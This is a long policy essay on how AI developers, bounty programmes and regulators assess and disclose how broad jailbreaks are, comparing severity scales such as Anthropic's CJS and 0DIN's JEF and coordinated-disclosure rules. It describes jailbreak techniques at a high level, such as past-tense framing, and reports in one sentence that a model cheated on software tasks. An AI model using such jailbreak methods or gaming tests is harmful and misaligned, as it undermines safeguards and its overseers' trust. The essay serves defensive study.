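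Ignorance explains this at least as well as motive. Bradbury admits that Okta overlooked the intruder's downloads for 14 days because the system logged them as a different kind of event from the one investigators were checking. Even an honest count of victims tends to rise as investigators find more, just as Anthropic's count of real-world attacks by its models rose from three to four. Calling the count "finalized" is harder to excuse, because it meant presenting the number of victims Okta had found as the total. A developer does the same when it calls a jailbreak narrow after a short search.

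### What people who report jailbreaks describe

The direct evidence for AI is mostly testimony. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to FAR.AI but contest the severity of its findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee to act on any particular report. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving biological, chemical and similar weapons, but grade the reports against a rubric that reporters can't see. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and attached screenshots, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

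Both writers are interested parties. Gleave's organisation does the kind of testing they want developers to take more seriously, Barton-Cooper is describing his own treatment, and together they propose a new body to grade reports independently. Their account is still believable, and xAI's silence is bad whatever the reason for it. But a developer that disputes a severity rating may be right, and an unanswered email may just mean nobody was reading the inbox. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't give a case in which a developer called a jailbreak narrow and someone then showed it was broad.

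Cases where a developer understated how far a failure reaches would be hard to find even if they were common, because the people best placed to contradict the developer have often agreed not to disclose what they found. Anthropic's closed programme bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts and findings.

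### What OpenAI published about its own model

OpenAI has published several findings that a company trying to understate its models' failures would have left out. Its GPT-5.6 card reports the universal jailbreaks UK AISI found, as well as one found by OpenAI's own automated search, which outsiders might never have learned about. It says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. It also reports that the model itself handles biology requests slightly less safely than GPT-5.5 did, and that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating unusually often on software tasks.

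OpenAI had little to lose by admitting some of this. It could announce each known jailbreak along with a fix. UK AISI might have published its results anyway, and a firm in the position Dye describes has little reason to hide what outsiders probably know. UK AISI's forecast of more such jailbreaks is better evidence of candor, because OpenAI published it without a fix to offer. The public account of the safeguards summarizes a longer internal report and omits details that might help attackers, so readers can't tell what else the internal report contains.

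### Reasons to overstate

The people who report failures aren't neutral either. Researchers gain prestige by publishing new flaws, as SecurityBrief notes. Bounty hunters have a financial reason to call a jailbreak universal, since Anthropic once offered up to $15,000 for a universal one. The developer that pays the bounty has a financial reason to deny that the jailbreak is universal, though $15,000 is trivial to a company of Anthropic's size. A rival can win customers if a government takes a competing model off the market, and security companies sell protection against the problems they describe as widespread.

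Evidence that reporters act on these motives is thin as well. Zhang and colleagues found that bounty companies were much more likely than other scorers to disagree with the NVD about whether a flaw could put a system out of action. They suggest that hunters may overstate the impact to qualify for a reward, but the result counts disagreements in both directions. Being a bounty company made no significant difference to the size of the gap in the overall score, and the data included only four such companies.

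*Research Reveals Major Flaws In CVE Program* (Expert Insights, 2025) reports that the security company Sonatype judged 62% of the scored flaws in open-source software to have overstated scores. Sonatype used its own ratings as the standard, so the 62% measures how often other scorers rated a flaw higher than Sonatype did.

Claims that overstate how far a failure reaches are usually easier to expose than claims that understate it. A reporter who calls a jailbreak universal has to produce successful attacks, and the developer can rerun them.

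### How often do developers act on the motive?

Nobody seems to have published a study that would settle whether developers understate how far a failure reaches. In such a study, outside testers could try the same tasks, for the same number of hours, on each of 50 jailbreaks that developers had called narrow and 50 that they had not described. If the two groups were broad equally often, calling a jailbreak "narrow" would give no information about its reach.

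Until someone measures how often developers call a broad jailbreak "narrow", readers have to guess. Suppose developers call 90% of narrow jailbreaks and 30% of broad ones "narrow". A reader who was 50% confident that a jailbreak was narrow should become 75% confident after the developer says so, because 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If developers instead call 80% of broad ones "narrow", the reader's confidence should rise only to 53%.

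AI developers have a clear incentive to understate how far a failure reaches, but there is no good estimate of how often they do. Software vendors show little sign of systematic bias when they score their own flaws, while companies that suffered break-ins seem to have hidden the worst ones. A reported jailbreak is more like a break-in in this respect, because the company controls most of the evidence. A developer's claim that a jailbreak is narrow is therefore weak evidence by itself, but considerably stronger if the developer publishes the search behind it, with numbers.

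## Can a severity score settle how broad a jailbreak is?

A severity score replaces an adjective such as "narrow" with a number that other people can check. Software security has used one for about two decades, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws such as Log4j's from 0 to 10. The non-profit Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams owns it, and Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* describes the current version, 4.0, as covering exploitability and impact. To score a flaw, an analyst answers fixed questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over the internet, whether the attacker needs a password or a victim who clicks on something, and how much the attacker can then read, change or shut down. A fixed procedure turns the answers into a number, and 9.0 or more counts as Critical. CVSS scores one flaw at a time,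 so it doesn't measure how many related flaws exist. A scale for jailbreaks needs some measure of this, because one technique can get a model to help with many harmful tasks.

### How Anthropic's draft scale works

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, just after the Fable 5 suspension ended. Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels. CJS-0 is merely "Informational", and the other four rise from Low (CJS-1) through Medium and High to Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes:

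| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Scanners or other models can already do it | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets, tasks or attack types does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much skill and effort does a working attack take? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
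| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public |

The scorer then adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. Adding makes sense if the levels rise exponentially. If each point doubles the risk, for example, three points on one axis and two on another multiply it by 2³ × 2² = 2⁵, or 32. But a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no risk, and no number of doublings can represent zero. Anthropic handles this case separately. If capability gain is zero, the scorer stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, whatever the other scores would have been.

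Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while getting a model to produce a database attack that common tutorials already teach is CJS-0.

Anthropic allows scorers to raise the calculated level but not to lower it. They might raise it if one output is extremely dangerous, if nobody can fix the weakness soon, or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another unfixed one. The level also affects how quickly Anthropic acts. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

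### The same total for narrow and broad jailbreaks

A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth, but its total can still be high. Here are three invented jailbreaks, on the assumption that every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does:

| Invented jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds one very serious flaw in widely used software and does nothing else | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
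| Gives modest help with almost any hacking task | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Gives expert help with almost any hacking task, but took trusted testers months to find | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The one-flaw jailbreak and the modest helper have the same total, even though the first is as narrow as possible and the second is as broad as possible. The jailbreak that gives expert help with everything totals only 9 out of 16 because it is hard to use and the testers kept it secret. It might well fall short of Critical unless Anthropic chose to raise its rating. Anthropic's statement that it found no "critical severity jailbreak" in Fable 5.1 therefore doesn't rule out a universal one.

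CVSS partly solves this problem. A published score usually comes with a short code that lists the analyst's answer to each question, so readers can see why the score is high. Similarly, a developer would tell readers much more about a jailbreak's breadth by publishing all four CJS scores than by publishing only the level.

Even Anthropic's breadth score combines targets, tasks and attack types, so a technique that finds one type of flaw in 1,000 programs could get the same score as one that performs five kinds of attack on a single program. Amazon's technique apparently worked on many codebases but only for a few tasks, and a single score can't show that difference.

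### Scores change when other models improve

Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available on the day of scoring. In its Log4Shell example, the same jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021 but scores CJS-0 today. The rule against lowering a score must therefore apply only within one assessment.

This is reasonable for measuring danger, but it makes the score a poor measure of breadth. Suppose a technique gets a model to find 50 kinds of flaw that no other public model can find. A rival then releases a model that finds all 50 for anyone who asks. The technique's level drops to CJS-0, although it still works for all 50. If the developer leaves it unfixed because of the lower score and then releases a stronger model, the technique may get the new model to find 50 kinds of flaw that the rival's model can't. By 0DIN's count, a few of the jailbreaks in its catalogue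 kept working through two or more Claude upgrades. Developers should therefore rescore old jailbreaks whenever they release a better model.

The choice of baseline also matters when one jailbreak works on several leading models. Each developer could score the jailbreak as zero capability gain on the grounds that attackers can get the same help from its rivals' jailbroken models. To avoid this, scorers have to compare the jailbroken model with other models that haven't been jailbroken.

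### Scoring Amazon's technique twice

The Amazon report shows how much can depend on one axis. The scores below are one possible reading of Anthropic's descriptions, and each axis again runs from 0 to 4.

If the technique gave attackers no capability gain, as Anthropic's reruns on weaker models suggest, it scores 0 for capability gain and its level is CJS-0, no matter how many codebases it worked on.

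But Anthropic published no success rates for those reruns, and Mitchell reports that a technique can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs. Suppose the jailbroken Fable 5 found a certain flaw every time, while the weaker models found it once in 20 attempts. An attacker with a weaker model would need 20 attempts on average and would have to check the results of each. Saving that work might be worth 1 point for capability gain, and the scorer would then have to consider the other axes:

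| Axis | No capability gain | Some capability gain | Reason for the score in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 1 | Saves time on flaws that other models sometimes find |
| Breadth | not scored | 2 | Many possible codebases, but only a few tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | not scored | 3 | Ordinary-sounding requests, followed by several manual steps |
| Discoverability | not scored | 4 | Anthropic described the approach publicly on June 12 |
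| Total | 0 | 10 | |

A total of 0 is Informational. If, for illustration, the totals from 1 to 16 were split evenly among the four higher levels, 10 would be High. A more lenient scorer might give 1 for breadth and 2 each for ease of weaponization and discoverability, lowering the total to 6, which would be Medium.

So one extra point for capability gain adds ten points to the total, because the nine points from the other axes then count too. Moussouris defended Fable 5 partly on the grounds that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without harming defensive work. On Anthropic's scale, the lack of a quick fix is a reason to raise the level, so scorers could go higher still.

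The scale would not have settled the June dispute, since Anthropic could have argued for CJS-0 and the government for High. But it would have shown them what to test. They could have run the technique and the weaker models 20 times each on the same flaws, including some hard ones, and compared the success rates.

### 0DIN's scale counts models and subjects

0DIN scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 with its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF). According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score takes into account how many vendors, models and subjects a technique works on. For each subject, software checks the model's answer for the content that a usable answer would contain. 0DIN accepts answers for its bounty programme if they score at least 70% on this check.

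JEF started with four subjects: an illegal drug, a nerve agent, a copyrighted novel and a censored political event. According to 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion Giving Back to the AI Safety Community*, a year of submissions showed that four were too few, because attackers kept using the same technique on new subjects. JEF now covers seven. 0DIN sells protection against jailbreaks, so it has a reason to describe them as broad, but its account fits with what UK AISI found when it tried its jailbreaks on many requests.

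JEF and CJS can move in opposite directions. A jailbreak that works on eight companies' chatbots earns more JEF points for each company. CJS gives no extra points for the number of models, and the jailbreak's capability gain may even be lower if the other models are equally capable and the scorer counts them as existing tools. JEF better measures how widely a technique works across models, but it is a worse measure of danger because a jailbreak can earn points for reproducing a novel that anyone can borrow from a library.

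Anyone can run the JEF software, so a reporter and a developer can apply the same check to the same answer. But developers can also see the seven subjects and train their models on them, so a low JEF score for a new model may only mean that its developer prepared for those subjects.

### Who should do the scoring?

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that people will doubt a scale owned by the companies whose models it is used to assess. It favors an independent owner such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its web security guidance, which is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The newsletter's writer is a founding member of that project and admits to being biased. Representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also founding members, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the developers' influence without removing it.

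Developers still seem to be leading the work. On November 10, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had proposed a CVSS-style system. It grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, criteria that overlap heavily with Anthropic's draft. A shared scale would make companies' claims easier to compare, even if the companies wrote it.

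Who applies the scale probably matters more than who writes it. If the rubric is public, the person who reported a jailbreak can score it too, and both sides can see which axis they disagree about. The rule against lowering the level limits a developer's discretion, but only after the developer has chosen the four scores. A developer that wants a low result can compare its model with weaker ones on easy tasks, find no capability gain and stop at CJS-0. An outsider should therefore choose the tasks for that comparison.

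*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that CAISI and the NSA do the assessment. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, test it on models across the industry, and rate it on four axes: universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the resulting content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain the technique). This would answer the objection that developers grade themselves, but companies might not consider the NSA neutral either, because it had reportedly pushed for export controls before Fable 5 came out.

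### Scoring only what testers have tried

Anthropic's breadth axis measures how many tasks a technique works on, but scorers can count only the tasks that someone has tried. Suppose one technique works on all three tasks that testers try, and another works on three of 60. If scorers count only successes, both techniques get the same breadth score, although the first may be universal and the second is almost certainly narrow.

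Scores can also become outdated quickly. According to CNAS, which cites Fable 5's model card, UK AISI found a jailbreak that worked in a single exchange in hours, and within days had extended it to long agent tasks. CNAS's depth axis would reflect that change because it distinguishes between single exchanges, longer conversations and long agent tasks.

Scoring only proven breadth is defensible, because a scale that gave points for suspected breadth would let anyone reporting a jailbreak call it universal without evidence. It is better to publish the number of tasks tried next to the number of successes, and to rescore the jailbreak when someone extends it. A result of 3 out of 3 leaves more doubt about how broad the jailbreak is than 3 out of 60 does, because fewer tasks were tried.

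### What a cyber-only score leaves out

CJS covers only cybersecurity, so a technique that produces malware and also helps with biological weapons gets no extra points for the biology. CNAS's universality axis, by contrast, ranks a jailbreak that works in several domains above one that works on many requests in a single domain.

Scoring each domain separately makes sense because capability gain needs a suitable baseline. For hacking, scorers can compare a jailbroken model with scanners and other models. For biology, they would have to compare it with textbooks, published papers and the help of a trained scientist, which is much harder to measure. The other three axes could carry over with few changes, and a developer could then publish one score per domain. For now, people who report biological jailbreaks to OpenAI or Anthropic can't check their grades this way because, according to Barton-Cooper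 and Gleave, both companies hide the rubrics from them.

Resilient Cyber also points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. Basic CVSS scores have a similar weakness, because they leave out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using CVSS scores to set federal patching deadlines and now uses a decision method that takes such facts into account. A developer can score a jailbreak on its own products, but each customer that connects the model to other systems has to work out how much damage the jailbreak could do there.

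## Which disclosure rules from software security help outsiders check scope?

Outsiders can check a developer's severity score only if they know that the jailbreak exists and what testers tried it on. Software companies and the people who find flaws in their products have argued for decades about disclosing this kind of information. They settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes after an agreed delay, called an embargo.

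### From private report to public advisory

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a company's login software. The researcher sends the company a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw, and the two agree on an embargo. During the embargo, the company confirms the flaw, looks for its cause and writes a fix. It then publishes an advisory listing the affected versions and the fixed version. If the company does nothing, the researcher can publish alone when the embargo ends.

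When a flaw affects several companies, the researcher can report it to CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, since 1988 it has accepted reports, arranged fixes among the affected vendors and published advisories once the fixes were out. No single vendor controls disclosure under this arrangement, so none can keep the flaw secret for good.

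### Deadlines

If a developer calls a flaw narrow in week two and a disclosure deadline makes the details public in week six, anyone can then look for wider forms of the flaw. Without a deadline, outsiders may never get the chance to check the claim.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets deadlines for other organisations when Anthropic's models find flaws in their software. For flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to share details after 30 days if they are critical or high-severity and after 45 days otherwise, or as soon as a patch is out. For flaws reported earlier, it allows 90 days. A vendor that is making progress can get 14 more days. If a vendor doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the flaw to an outside coordinator.

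Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic shortened the deadline because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Suppose that chance used to be 10% a month, or 27% over a 90-day embargo (1 − 0.9³). If AI tools raise it to 30% a month, the chance is 66% over a 90-day embargo and 30% over a 30-day one.

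However, a short deadline may lead a developer to fix only the case it received. Thirty days is probably enough to block a reported wording, but it may not be enough to search for variants and retrain a classifier. Reporters could reduce this problem by granting extensions only to developers that are running a variant search.

Anthropic gives vendors a deadline when it reports flaws to them, but that timetable doesn't generally cover flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. In its bug bounty terms dated May 7, 2026, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to act promptly, but it sets no date for a fix. It says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, yet it asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until they have its written confirmation.

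### Lists of affected versions

A list of affected versions is a public claim about scope that anyone can check. When Apache rated the second Log4j flaw as minor, outsiders could install the version in question, attack it and show that Apache was wrong. Outsiders have nothing comparable to test when a developer only calls a model vulnerability "narrow".

For a jailbreak, a list could look like this invented one, based on a battery of 40 harmful tasks:

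| Product | Tasks unlocked before the fix | Tasks unlocked after the fix | Last tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, chat app | 12 of 40 | 0 of 40 | September 20 |
| Large model, programming interface | 31 of 40 | 2 of 40 | September 20 |
| Small model, chat app | not tested | not tested | – |
| Previous large model | 35 of 40 | not tested | August 28 |

The "not tested" entries may be the most useful, because they show an outsider where to look first. A developer that had tested this jailbreak only in the chat app could honestly have called it fairly narrow.

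CERT/CC's own lists are too coarse for checking the scope of a model vulnerability. According to the disclaimer in a machine-readable note that Cullen wrote for CERT/CC, such notes mainly identify vendors, not products, and support only two statuses, "known_affected" and "known_not_affected". Outsiders need a status for each model, because one developer may offer several with different safeguards, and a way to tell which models are untested, because those may still be vulnerable.

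Reporters also often leave out details needed to check a flaw's scope. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Developers told them that, to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, the version, the user's location and whether the user reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most of the systems ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. A flaw may therefore seem to affect only one product because that is the one the reporter happened to use.

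### Telling several vendors at once

In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute says that someone who spots a problem in one system isn't checking whether other vendors have the same weakness. Rival developers can check this quickly. Suppose a developer says that a jailbreak affects only its own model. A coordinator sends the technique to four rivals under embargo, each tries it on 40 tasks, and three find that it works on more than half. This disproves the developer's claim before anything becomes public and gives the rivals time to protect their users.

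Rivals also have a reason to answer "not affected", so the coordinator should ask them for numbers or run the tests itself. When CERT/CC warned developers in 2025 about two jailbreaks that worked on most leading chatbots, it published a statement from only one developer. McIlvenny now expects CERT/CC to be able to provide "cross-platform examination", which would let it rely less on vendors' answers.

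When Anthropic finds a pattern in ordinary software that affects many projects at once, it aims to tell all of them before it publishes. For jailbreaks, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. After UK AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, called such findings "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

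Developers do share some information privately. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told a US House subcommittee that all six of the forum's members have joined a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which make five of the eight chatbots in CERT/CC's 2025 warning. The makers of the other three, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral, aren't members.

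Outsiders can't tell how often members use this channel, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish this information. The law may also discourage sharing. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export control rules, which could matter a lot if a US developer wants to warn a Chinese one.

### Which developers accept jailbreak reports?

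*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 vendors. It found that 36% offered no way to report a flaw and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

Among the leading developers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found these arrangements in August 2026:

| Developer | Kind of jailbreak | Who can report | What the reporter may reveal |
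|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity, on Fable 5 | Anyone, unpaid, with no confidentiality agreement | The findings, once the timing is agreed; the same jailbreak to other affected vendors |
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants who sign an agreement | Nothing without express consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants who sign an agreement | Nothing without express consent; the agreement covers prompts, outputs, findings and messages |
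| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Any | Jailbreaks are outside their disclosure programmes, where these exist | No agreed terms |

Suppose Anthropic calls two reported jailbreaks narrow, one for hacking and one for chemistry, and both reporters know of 30 tasks on which their technique works. The first can publish that number after agreeing a date with Anthropic. The second can't publish it without Anthropic's consent. Readers should therefore give more weight to Anthropic's claims about cyber jailbreaks, because the people best placed to contradict them are free to do so. (The freedom would be worth more with a date by which Anthropic has to agree.)

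The closed programmes also make it harder to find out whether a jailbreak affects other companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether someone who has signed one developer's agreement may report the same jailbreak to another.

These programmes do help test scope in one way, by paying for jailbreaks that work broadly. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes how Anthropic challenged researchers to find universal jailbreaks for classifiers it hadn't yet released. A participant who finds a jailbreak that works on one question has a good reason to try it on others. Outsiders then do the variant search that a developer might skip, but only the developer learns the result.

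Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products to report jailbreaks. A user can mark an answer as unsafe but can't describe the method that produced it, so Google learns almost nothing about what else the method can do. Google says it doesn't run a disclosure programme because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If Google is right, jailbreaks probably aren't narrow, since a flaw that takes years of work by several disciplines to fix is unlikely to be confined to one request.

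### Permission to search for variants

Developers' usage policies generally prohibit trying to get harmful outputs, so a researcher who tests 300 variants may break the rules with each one. Security researchers have the same problem with software, so many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test their systems in good faith.

Anthropic's bug bounty terms include a safe harbour, but they exclude jailbreaks from the programme and give an email address for reporting them. Someone who reported a jailbreak to that address in May 2026 couldn't easily tell whether the safe harbour applied. Barton-Cooper and Gleave raise the same doubt about developers in general.

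A safe harbour copied from software security might not allow a proper test of scope, even if its terms are clear. Anthropic's terms forbid researchers from exploiting a flaw further than necessary to prove it exists. This limit is sensible for a customer database, where one record proves the flaw and copying 1,000 would harm people. One successful jailbreak also shows that a flaw exists, but it gives almost no evidence of how broad the flaw is.

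The payment rules could also discourage researchers from searching for variants. Anthropic pays one bounty for all flaws that share an underlying cause, so a researcher who spends a week showing that 20 failures have one cause earns the same as someone who reports a single failure, and may earn less than someone who presents the 20 as unrelated. The rule sensibly keeps the company from paying 20 times for one bug, but a programme that wanted to learn about scope could pay extra for evidence that failures share a cause.

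Testers also need to keep their accounts. Anthropic promises not to take legal action but doesn't mention bans, and a good monitoring system will flag a tester who sends hundreds of harmful requests. If a ban interrupts the search, the vulnerability can look narrow just because the tester never tried the remaining tasks. Developers could solve this by giving approved testers special accounts with an agreed list of tasks and a maximum number of attempts.

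However, a company can't promise immunity from criminal law. Longpre and colleagues point out that merely possessing child sexual abuse material can be illegal, even if a model generated it. So outside researchers can't safely run an ordinary transfer test for that kind of harm.

### Proposals for a shared channel

According to Carnegie Mellon University, participants at a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways to share reports. Longpre and others developed these ideas in a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. In *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, Myers describes their plans for a website for submitting reports and their talks about piloting a Disclosure Coordination Center.

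FLARE-AI, a website released as a demonstration on July 1, 2026, turns one form into a standard report that several organisations can read. The form has up to 30 questions, six of them required. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. FLARE-AI can pass reports to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure, and CERT/CC staff can contact the affected developers. At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly.

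FLARE-AI makes it easier to report a jailbreak to many developers, but it doesn't test anything. It suggests recipients based on what the reporter enters, so a researcher who has tried a jailbreak on one model may report it only to that model's developer, unless the researcher guesses, or CERT/CC's staff notice, that other models have the same flaw.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further and set up an independent clearinghouse. It would check who its reporters are, grade jailbreaks against a common rubric, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help researchers publish and pay them from a fund that developers contribute to. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

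A clearinghouse seems the most useful of the proposals for checking scope, because it could compare reports across companies. If three developers each receive a report of the same jailbreak technique and each call it narrow, only someone who sees all three reports can tell that the technique is the same. Outsiders could also see from the published figures whether a developer kept receiving "isolated" jailbreaks of the same kind.

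However, the clearinghouse would depend on the developers for money and cooperation, which would give them some influence over it. Meserole prefers to build on existing channels, arguing that this is faster and more effective than creating new institutions. It probably is faster, but the forum's members share mainly with each other, so the public would still have to trust a developer's claim about a jailbreak's scope. A central store of unfixed jailbreaks would also be an attractive target for thieves. Longpre and colleagues' FLARE-AI avoids this risk by not storing reports centrally, but a clearinghouse that compares reports would have to keep them somewhere.

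British officials have concentrated on how a single company should run its disclosure programme. *From bugs to bypasses*, which the UK AI Security Institute wrote with the National Cyber Security Centre in September 2025, recommends that developers define what counts as a success, deal with known weaknesses before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique IDs. Infosecurity Magazine summarises these principles in *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Trackable, reproducible reports help most with scope, since a tester can rerun a well-documented jailbreak on a later model. The two bodies also warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, and left open how companies should handle attacks that transfer across models.

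### Where jailbreaks differ from software bugs

Software disclosure rules assume that someone can find a flaw, fix it and say which version has the fix. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that flaws in machine-learning models are often harder to identify precisely. *Position* (2024), a paper on AI security reporting, argues that adapting existing processes is "doomed to fail", partly because of unsolved questions such as who owns a vulnerability. That seems too pessimistic, since CERT/CC warned several developers about the 2025 jailbreaks seven weeks before publishing. But some steps need to change.

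It may be impossible to patch a jailbreak completely. Suppose a shop's chatbot revealed a discount code in 70% of attempts, and a new filter lowers that to 2%. In a software advisory, the shop would have to choose between "affected" and "fixed", and both would mislead. It would do better to publish the success rates before and after the fix, measured on variants that the filter's developers hadn't seen. An embargo that lasts until a jailbreak is fixed might never end, so jailbreak embargoes need a set end date even more than software embargoes do.

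Safeguards can also change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic says that Fable 5's classifiers may change in response to feedback and experience. A list of affected models is therefore reliable only for the day of the test, and someone has to rerun old jailbreaks regularly to keep the list current.

iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a December 2026 complaint from a researcher who reported two working jailbreaks to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". The researcher says they tried one again shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut in November and found that exactly the same prompts worked. The researcher also says that Anthropic didn't answer further reports. This is one side's story from a secondary source. If it is accurate, the fix may never have worked, or it may have worked until a later change to the model or its safeguards undid it. Outsiders could tell which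 if Anthropic had published the date of the fix and the models on which it passed testing.

After a vendor patches its software, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. Chatbot users don't have to install anything, because the developer can change the chatbot for everyone at once, and that is a reason to wait less time after a jailbreak is fixed. It doesn't apply to models that people have downloaded, since the developer can't repair those copies.

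Techniques that work on several companies' models pose the greater danger. If one developer fixes its model and publishes the technique, attackers can use it on the others. The embargo then has to last until the slowest developer is ready, or until a deadline, so that one unresponsive company can't keep everyone else from publishing.

### How much should stay secret?

The case for confidentiality is stronger for jailbreaks than for most software flaws. An attacker who has only a general description of a bug usually still has a lot of skilled work to do, but some jailbreaks fit into one sentence that any reader can try, such as "ask about it in the past tense". If the technique unlocks detailed help with a chemical weapon, publishing it too early could contribute to many deaths, and the benefit of informing the public wouldn't outweigh that harm.

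Secrecy protects people less as time passes. If there is a 10% chance each month that someone else finds the same technique, there is a 72% chance that someone will find it within a year. Anthropic shortened its disclosure deadlines for vulnerabilities in other companies' software because it expects faster rediscovery, and the same reasoning is an argument against keeping jailbreaks secret permanently. It doesn't justify publishing a working chemical weapons jailbreak after 30 days, since there may still be no fix.

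Developers can also publish a jailbreak's scope without revealing the technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that confidentiality agreements should cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but they want researchers to be able to describe their work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable period, and to tell governments and other affected developers. A sentence such as "a technique unlocked 31 of 40 chemistry requests until September 3" would help an attacker very little, but it would refute a claim that the jailbreak had worked on only one request.

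Strict agreements may also reduce the number of people who look for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter on OpenAI's biology bounty who said the subject was a good fit but that signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask". A few online comments can't show how many skilled testers stay away. Testers who stay away can still publish jailbreaks on social media, where attackers may see them before the developer has fixed them.

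A ban on revealing anything about a fixed jailbreak is hard to defend on safety grounds. But there is good reason to keep its exact wording secret for a while, because the fix may not stop close variants and the same wording may work on another company's model. Someone has to test for both possibilities before publishing the wording, and under the closed programmes, only the developer is clearly free to arrange those tests.

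## What can regulators do to check a developer's claim?

Outsiders who doubt that a jailbreak is narrow usually depend on the developer for evidence. A regulator may be able to demand the developer's test records, test the model itself or order a wider fix. The European Union gives one authority all of these powers. The main laws and bodies in the United States and Britain cover only parts of the job:

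| Place | Who can demand information | Who can run tests | Who can compel a wider fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The European Commission | The Commission's AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints | The Commission |
| California | The state receives incident reports and risk summaries, and the attorney general can sue | Nobody, under the state's frontier AI law | Nobody, under that law |
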